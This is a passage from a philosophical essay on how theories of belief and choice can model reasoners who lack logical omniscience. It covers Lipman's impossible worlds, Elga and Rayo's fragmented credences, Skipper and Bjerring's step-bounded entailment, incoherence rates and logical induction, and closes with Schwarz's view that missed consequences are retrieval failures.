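| Brass band | 5 | 6 | Allowed | w is below 1.2 |
| Quiet toy car | 2 | 3 | Not yet made | A ban requires w above 1.5 |
| Loud toy car | 4 | 3 | Not yet made | A ban requires w above 0.75 |

Every value of w from 0.4 to 1.2 allows the quiet toy car. The council may never have thought of one, but a perfect reasoner who knew its past decisions and the facts about the car could work out the answer. Values below 0.75 allow the loud toy car and values above 0.75 ban it, so no amount of reasoning can settle that case. If the council lets the loud car in, w must be below 0.75 from then on. This is a precise version of Hart's claim that deciding a new case makes an aim more determinate.

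The word "equally" in the test is harder to make precise, because which verdict has the wider range of values depends on the measure used. The values of w that favor a ban on the loud car run from 0.75 to 1.2, a slightly wider range than the values that favor allowing it, which run from 0.4 to 0.75. If we instead measure how much noise the council would accept for one unit of pleasure, which is 1/w, the values that favor a ban run from about 0.83 to 1.33, and the values that favor allowing the car have the wider range, from 1.33 to 2.5. The test can show that the council's past decisions left both verdicts open, but the widths of the ranges can't show which verdict was closer to what the council wanted.

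The test also assumes that the earlier commitments are consistent. If the council had once banned a flute player who caused 1 unit of noise and gave 3 units of pleasure, w would have to be above 3. That conflicts with its decision about the band, so no value of w would fit all its decisions. The council would have to give up one of them before it could extrapolate from the rest, and the answer about the toy car might depend on which one it gave up.

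The greatest practical difficulty is deciding what counts as a commitment. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, separates a person's stable background attitudes from the preferences she constructs for a particular decision. Only the background attitudes should count here, because a preference formed in answer to the question can't show what she wanted before she was asked. A disposition to answer a certain way doesn't count either if an irrelevant change in wording would reverse it.

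People are also good at finding reasons afterward, as the participants did when they defended photographs they had not chosen. If the farmer refuses to donate her heart, she can probably recall an earlier belief that supports her refusal, and she could have recalled a different one if she had agreed. A fair test would therefore record her commitments before she decides, then ask someone else to argue for each side from the same list.

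If the list includes the farmer's firm belief that a body must be buried whole, we can extrapolate that she would refuse. If it shows only that she values both a decent burial and her neighbors' lives, and she has never had to choose between them, either answer would be partly invented. A court that makes such a choice usually writes it down, and later courts can treat it as a precedent. But the farmer's choice settles what she wants only if she remembers it and stands by it.

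## Can a theory of belief and choice do without logical omniscience?

A town council's earlier decisions may already imply what it should do about a quiet toy car, even if nobody has worked that out. A theory that describes such a council, or Savage's bettor, cannot assume logical omniscience, but it should still count some mistakes as errors. It should allow for a person who is unsure of a remote digit of π, and still count it as an error to be more confident that tomorrow will be sunny and windy than that it will be sunny. Building a theory that does both has proved surprisingly hard.

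### Impossible worlds based on a person's choices

The simplest way to allow for mathematical ignorance is to keep Savage's theory and add inconsistent states. Lipman sees two problems with this, besides the huge number of extra acts. The first is deciding which inconsistent states to add. A person who doesn't see that 200 times 1 is 200 would need a state in which it isn't, and it is hard to justify including anything so strange. The second is that Savage's theory requires a person to have sensible preferences after learning that any given event has occurred. With inconsistent states, she might have to choose an envelope after learning that A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

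Lipman therefore works in the opposite direction, starting with the consistent states and the usual acts. He assumes that we know how a person would rank the acts after each consistent message she might receive, and uses those rankings to determine which impossible worlds to add.

He calls two messages "recognized equivalent" if they are true in the same consistent states and the person ranks all acts the same way after either. Ben's two messages about a random number from 10 to 99, that it was divisible by 3 and that its digits added up to a multiple of 3, are equivalent. But Ben does not recognize this, since only the first made him give up $5 for a ticket that paid $30 if the number was divisible by 9.

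Lipman then orders messages by how much information they give a person. One message gives her at least as much information as another if she recognizes the two as equivalent, or if she recognizes the first as equivalent to both together. If hearing about the digits makes no difference to Ben once he knows that the number is divisible by 3, then the message about divisibility gives him at least as much information as the message about the digits. The reverse is false, because the news about divisibility still changes his choice if he has heard only about the digits.

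A message that tells a person more must rule out more of her states. Ben therefore needs some states in which the digits add up to a multiple of 3 but the number is not divisible by 3. The following probabilities fit his choices:

| Kind of state | Number of states | Total probability | States in which the ticket pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 3, and digits add up to a multiple of 3 | 30 | 1/3 | 10 |
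| Neither | 60 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Not divisible by 3, but digits add up to a multiple of 3 (impossible) | 60 | 1/2 | 0 |

Before Ben hears anything, the ticket has a 1/9 probability of paying and is worth $3.33. If he hears that the number is divisible by 3, only the first row remains and the ticket is worth $10. If he hears about the digits, the first and last rows remain, with a total probability of 5/6. The ticket is then worth $30 × (1/9)/(5/6), or $4, so he keeps the $5. Ben now maximizes expected utility and updates in the usual way, although he gives half of his probability to states that cannot occur.

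Lipman proves that such a set of states exists if and only if the person's ordering of messages meets two conditions. The ordering must be transitive, and she must learn at least as much from one message as from a group of messages exactly when she learns at least as much from that message as from each member of the group. If a utility function can also represent her ranking of acts after each message, she maximizes expected utility over the enlarged set of states under one further mild condition.

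He admits that transitivity excludes a person who can do only a fixed amount of reasoning. Suppose Quinn has time for only one inference. He can infer q from p, and r from q, but if he hears p he runs out of time before reaching r. Quinn therefore learns at least as much from p as from q, and at least as much from q as from r, but he does not learn as much from p as from r. No set of states can represent this, because if q is true in all the states where p is true, and r is true in all the states where q is true, then r is true in all the states where p is true.

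The other condition excludes people who learn nothing from either of two hints alone but a good deal from both together. Lipman finds this situation quite plausible too. These gaps are serious because running out of time and failing to combine facts are two of the most common ways to miss a consequence.

Even when the conditions hold, the impossible worlds are hard to interpret. Different sets of worlds can fit the same responses, and Lipman doesn't restrict an act's payoffs in the worlds he adds. His model can therefore represent even a perfect reasoner who violates the sure-thing principle as maximizing expected utility. Kate, who disliked unknown chances in Ellsberg's problem, could be such a reasoner. The stricter model of Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, however, could not explain her prices by missed implications. So the added worlds describe how a person responds to information and need not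 correspond to any mistake in her reasoning.

### A chain of obvious steps

Lipman's model also permits a person to learn that it is sunny and windy without inferring that it is sunny. Requiring her credences to respect every obvious implication would rule this out, but Elga and Rayo (2021) show in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that no single set of credences can meet this requirement and still leave the difficult implications open. Suppose a proof leads from A to Z in 25 obvious steps. If a person's credence does not fall at any step, she must be at least as confident of Z as of A, even if she has never seen the proof.

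Skipper and Bjerring make the same point about impossible worlds in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. If Z follows from A by a series of obvious steps, any world where A is true and Z is not must break at least one of those steps. So a theory cannot admit worlds with hidden contradictions while excluding all worlds with obvious mistakes.

They also criticize Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal. Garber limited a person's credences to the sentences relevant to her problem, and treated "A entails B" as one more simple sentence that she could be unsure of. A physicist could then discover that quantum mechanics implies some observation. But even a small vocabulary can produce extremely complicated logical truths, and Garber's physicist has to be certain of all of them. Other theorists let impossible worlds break the laws of classical logic but require them to obey a weaker logic, so people in these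 theories are still omniscient about the weaker logic.

Giving up coherence altogether causes trouble for a theory of choice. Elga and Rayo imagine someone who can press a piano key with the ring finger of her left hand. One could describe this as using the second finger from the left or the fourth finger from the right. If her credences are incoherent, the two descriptions may have different expected utilities, and we need a reason to prefer one description. Elga and Rayo don't claim that this problem can't be solved, but they prefer to avoid it.

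### Several sets of credences in one mind

In Elga and Rayo's main example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a difficult logic puzzle by noon, which is seconds away. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson should obviously look at the note. But according to the standard theory, he is already certain of the answer because it is a logical truth, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

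Elga and Rayo give Watson several sets of credences, each of which guides him in a different kind of situation, called a choice condition. An "access table" lists each choice condition with its credences. In their example, someone trying to complete a six-letter word ending in MT knows how to spell "dreamt", but the word doesn't occur to her. Her credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is high in the table's row for being asked about the word, but low in the row for working on the puzzle without the word in mind.

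The credences in each row are coherent, and the person chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to the row she is in. Her beliefs depend on how she would act across all the rows, so a low credence in one row doesn't mean she has forgotten how to spell "dreamt". Watson can likewise be unsure of the answer in the row that matters, which makes it rational for him to look at the note.

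The table also solves the problem of obvious steps. In each row, a person who understands "and", "or" and "not" must apply them correctly to the sentences she is attending to. If she is attending to "sunny" and "windy", she can't be more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny". But she needs to respect each step of a long proof only in the rows where she is attending to it, so she may never put all the steps together.

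Elga and Rayo allow for logical ignorance within coherent credences by using possible worlds in which words such as "and" have different meanings. Watson can then be unsure whether a complicated sentence is true, even though it is false in every world where the words have their usual meanings.

Suppose one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet on a sentence built from S ("it is sunny") and W ("it is windy"):

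((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The bet costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true. If Watson gives it a credence of 0.2 at first glance, he expects a profit of £15 and should accept. But he can also examine the sentence one part at a time:

| Part he attends to | What he learns |
|---|---|
| (S and not W) or S | This is true exactly when S is |
| (S and W) or W | This is true exactly when W is |
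| not (W and S) | S and W can't both be true |
| The whole sentence | It requires S and W to be true, and also not both true |

At each step he updates all his rows on what he has learned, using the ordinary Bayesian rule. By the end his credence in the sentence is 0, and he declines the bet.

This theory treats thinking as an option with an expected utility like any other. Suppose Savage's bettor wins $10 if she names a remote digit of π. A guess is worth $1 to her. If the effort of computing the digit costs her the equivalent of $3, computing it is worth $7, so she should compute it. If the effort costs the equivalent of $20, she should guess. Savage asked for an allowance for the cost of thinking much like this one.

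It also leads to a regress, as Elga and Rayo acknowledge. Deciding whether to compute takes thought, so does deciding whether to spend thought on that decision, and so on without end. They leave this problem for further work and claim only to have modeled some aspects of the choice. They explain separately that expected utility is a standard by which a theorist judges Watson's choice of what to think about, not a calculation he carries out. One could use this distinction to stop the regress, but the theory would then give Watson no method for meeting the standard.

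The rule about attention is sometimes too strict. In an example Elga and Rayo credit to Dogramaci, a poker player waiting for a card gives "ace" a credence of 4/52, "heart" 13/52, and "ace and heart" 1/52. If she is attending to "ace" and "heart", the rule requires her to give "ace or heart" exactly 16/52, although nobody would blame her for not doing the sum. Elga and Rayo call their model a toy and expect that a realistic account of what is obvious will be messy. They also need to avoid dividing the rows too finely, because a table with a separate row for every occasion would list what the person does without explaining it.

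### Counting the steps

Skipper and Bjerring give a person one set of credences and put no limit on how incoherent those credences can be at any time. Their model describes her logical ability by how her credences could change if she reasoned. It specifies a list of inference rules and a number n, the most steps she can take. One sentence "n-entails" another if she can derive the second from the first in at most n steps.

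Suppose one of the rules is that "A and B" implies each of its parts. Getting from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to "A and B" takes one step, and getting from "A and B" to A takes another. If n is 1, a person can make either of these inferences but cannot infer A from "(A and B) and (A and B)". So Quinn, whom Lipman's model could not represent, is an ordinary case in this model.

To see how reasoning changes credences, suppose Rosa gives "it will rain" a credence of 0.7 but "it will rain or snow" only 0.3. The model represents her with three worlds:

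| World | Probability | True before she reasons | True after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Rain; rain or snow | Rain; rain or snow |
| 2 (impossible) | 0.4 | Rain | Rain; rain or snow |
| 3 | 0.3 | Neither | Neither |

When Rosa infers "rain or snow" from "rain", a fuller world with the same probability replaces the second one, and her credence in "rain or snow" rises to 0.7. Skipper and Bjerring prove more generally that if A n-entails B and a person's credence in A is x, some line of reasoning within her reach would bring her credence in B to at least x. She can also become certain of any logical truth that she can prove in n steps.

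Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that this describes what a person can infer, not what she should infer. Rosa breaks no rule of the model if she keeps her original credences forever. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory should not tell people which inferences to make, just as it doesn't tell them which evidence to collect. Someone who drew every conclusion within reach would fill her mind with trivialities, as Harman warned.

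This is a good reply if Rosa has no reason to think about snow. It is less convincing if a bookmaker offers her bets on both claims, because the bookmaker could exploit a mistake that she could correct in one step. Under the model, people who think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller are also not at fault, though they could do better.

"Can" is also too generous because, in the model, a person can infer anything that has a short derivation, whether or not she would ever find it. Checking that 181 times 457 is 82,717 takes only a few steps, but someone given only 82,717 has to find the two factors first. If ten inferences are available at each step, there are ten billion possible derivations of ten steps, and perhaps only one of them reaches the conclusion she needs. Parikh's point about Goldbach's conjecture applies here too, since a short demonstration can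 exist without anyone knowing where to look for it.

### Measuring how incoherent a person is

Seidenfeld and colleagues propose accepting that people's credences about mathematics are incoherent and using the degree of incoherence as a guide. They measure it as a rate, the loss a bookmaker could force on them relative to the size of the bets. Some earlier responses to Savage instead relaxed the requirement that a person with credences in some claims also have credences in their combinations.

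The rate lets us compare different mistakes. Carol, whose credences were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, was certain to lose at least $2 on three bets with a total payout of $10 each. If we count the total payouts as the stakes, her rate is 2/30, or about 0.07. Ben was certain to lose 17 cents on two $1 tickets, a rate of 0.085. Once he learns the rule about digits, he can give both claims a credence of one-third, and no bookmaker can exploit those credences.

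A calculation can also reduce the rate without removing the incoherence completely. Consider again a ticket that pays the sixth decimal of π in dollars, which is $2. Suppose that a woman considers every digit she has not ruled out equally likely, and will buy or sell the ticket at its average value:

| What she has worked out | Her price | Guaranteed loss | Loss divided by the largest possible payout, $9 |
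|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.50 | $2.50 | 0.28 |
| The digit is below 8 | $3.50 | $1.50 | 0.17 |
| The digit is below 5 | $2.00 | $0 | 0 |
| The digit is above 1 | $5.50 | $3.50 | 0.39 |

In the third row her price is right by luck. She still gives each of five digits a credence of 0.2, so a bookmaker who knows the answer can exploit her with a different ticket. The last row is more troubling because her price is worse than before, even though she has correctly ruled out 0 and 1.

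She could still have expected the calculation to help. Before she starts, she considers all ten digits equally likely, so she expects her price of $4.50 to be wrong by $2.50 on average. If she calculates whether the digit is above 1, her price will become $5.50 if it is and $0.50 if it isn't. She expects the average error to then be 0.2 × $0.50 + 0.8 × $2, or $1.70. So she has a reason to calculate even though, in this case, the result makes her more incoherent.

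The rate itself is a less useful guide for her, because she can't work out how incoherent her price is without knowing the digit. An observer who knows the digit can measure her progress exactly, but she has to estimate it from the same incoherent credences. The rate also depends on how we measure the stakes. If she buys the ticket for $4.50 and we divide her loss by that price instead of the largest payout, the first rate in the table doubles to 0.56.

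### Prices for mathematical statements

Another response is to judge a person's credences by how they develop over unlimited time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat credences as market prices. Each day, a reasoner sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner tries to anticipate what it will prove.

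Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can work out its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On a given day, a trader's holdings have a possible value for each assignment of true and false to the statements that fits what the prover has established so far. The trader exploits the prices if these possible values have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed amount.

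The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the prices for unlimited profit. It is a weaker version of the requirement to avoid a Dutch book, which a bettor fails if de Finetti's bookmaker knows even one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. Prices can meet the new criterion even if a trader who happens to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true makes a limited profit on it.

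For any theorem prover, Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm whose prices meet the criterion. It simulates a growing number of traders and searches for prices at which their combined orders can make almost no profit. For example, if a trader buys a share when the price is below 50 cents and sells when it is above, the algorithm sets the price at 50 cents. If the trader would buy at any price, it sets the price at $1, where buying can't make a profit. Traders' orders have to change continuously with the price, because otherwise such prices might not exist.

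The criterion is powerful because a persistent mistake gives some trader an unlimited source of income. If the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time. The price must eventually settle. Similarly, if A implies B, but A still cost 60 cents and B 50 cents long after the prover had established the implication, a trader could sell a share of A and buy one of B every day, keeping at least 10 cents each time. This gap must therefore close too.

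In the limit, the prices are coherent probabilities. The price of every provable statement approaches $1, and that of every refutable statement approaches $0. A statement that is neither ends up with a price strictly between the two. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, for example, the prover will eventually check a counterexample and its price will approach $0. If the conjecture is true but unprovable in the prover's system, the reasoner remains uncertain forever.

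The prices can also reflect patterns long before the prover reaches the individual cases. If they gave each successive digit of π a probability of 0.5 of being a 7, a trader could sell those shares and gain about 40 cents on average, because only about one digit in ten is a 7. If there is no efficient way to predict the digits, the price for remote ones must approach 10 cents, the answer that Savage's bettor would give. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), lists twelve properties that theorists have wanted in a reasoner who is not omniscient. They designed the criterion to secure only two of these, that the prices are computable and that traders can't exploit them, and they derive the other ten.

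But the criterion barely constrains a reasoner's beliefs on any given day. Suppose that a program produces one number when given the input 7. We can tell without running it that "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" cannot both be true. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner could be certain of both until the program finished and still be coherent in the limit. Their stronger results require the reasoner to learn such patterns before it can check each case, but those results also describe behavior over time and set no useful deadline.

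They also prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the sequence meets the criterion. A reasoner could therefore consider "sunny and windy" more likely than "sunny" for the first million days, longer than any human life, and still meet the criterion. This makes the criterion a poor standard for judging a person's credences today, although it is impressive evidence that mathematical uncertainty can follow systematic laws.

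Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and the criterion doesn't limit how long it may take to set its prices. It also doesn't select which questions to work on, so it can't help a bettor decide whether to calculate or guess.

### Finding what one already knows

In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz argues that most proposals overlook the real problem. He first sets aside cases in which a person is unsure only about words. For example, someone walking around in a T-shirt may know how warm it is but not whether people would call it 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Elga and Rayo's worlds, in which words work differently, suit such cases well.

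They suit Schwarz's own examples less well. In one, he explained to his ten-year-old daughter why the rule about divisibility by 3 works. If a number has the digits a and b, it equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. Schwarz says his daughter already knew each of these facts and what the words and symbols meant, and that the explanation only made explicit what she knew.

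A bad move in chess is a clearer example, because it needn't involve words. Suppose a player who knows how every piece moves makes a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. If someone explained the threat to him, he would agree with each step and learn no new fact about the position. He had all the information he needed but did not work out what followed from it.

Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds help to explain this. If the player considered his move safe, we would have to say which impossible situation he had in mind. Perhaps it was one where the opponent's bishop could not move, or one where the bishop's move posed no threat. Neither is plausible, since the player would have rejected both if asked.

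Schwarz finds the idea of several sets of credences more promising but still too crude. A typical player can combine two or three facts about a position and act on the result, but fails when he needs seven or eight. Dividing his knowledge into fragments doesn't explain this limit. Elga and Rayo could say that he has access only to what follows from the moves he is attending to, but that merely describes the limit. Counting steps, as Skipper and Bjerring do, seems closer to what Schwarz wants, because it distinguishes short combinations from long ones. However, a strong player may see a threat five moves deep at a glance and miss a two-move threat in an unfamiliar position, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

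According to Schwarz, people store a great deal of information in many formats and have to retrieve it in the format a task requires. Retrieval can fail because the conversion is too difficult or because the memory is hard to find. The person trying to think of a word ending in MT has stored its spelling in a way that lets her write the word but not search for it by its last two letters. A realistic theory would have to describe such failures without making assumptions about every detail of how human memory works. Schwarz is not sure that this is possible, since the failures may have no simple description in terms of beliefs and choices.

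His objection is strongest against theories meant to explain or predict which consequences people miss. It matters less when a bettor is deciding whether to compute a digit of π, because he knows which method to use and roughly how long it takes. The chess player can decide to spend another minute looking for threats, but he can't tell how much that would help when he doesn't know what he has overlooked.
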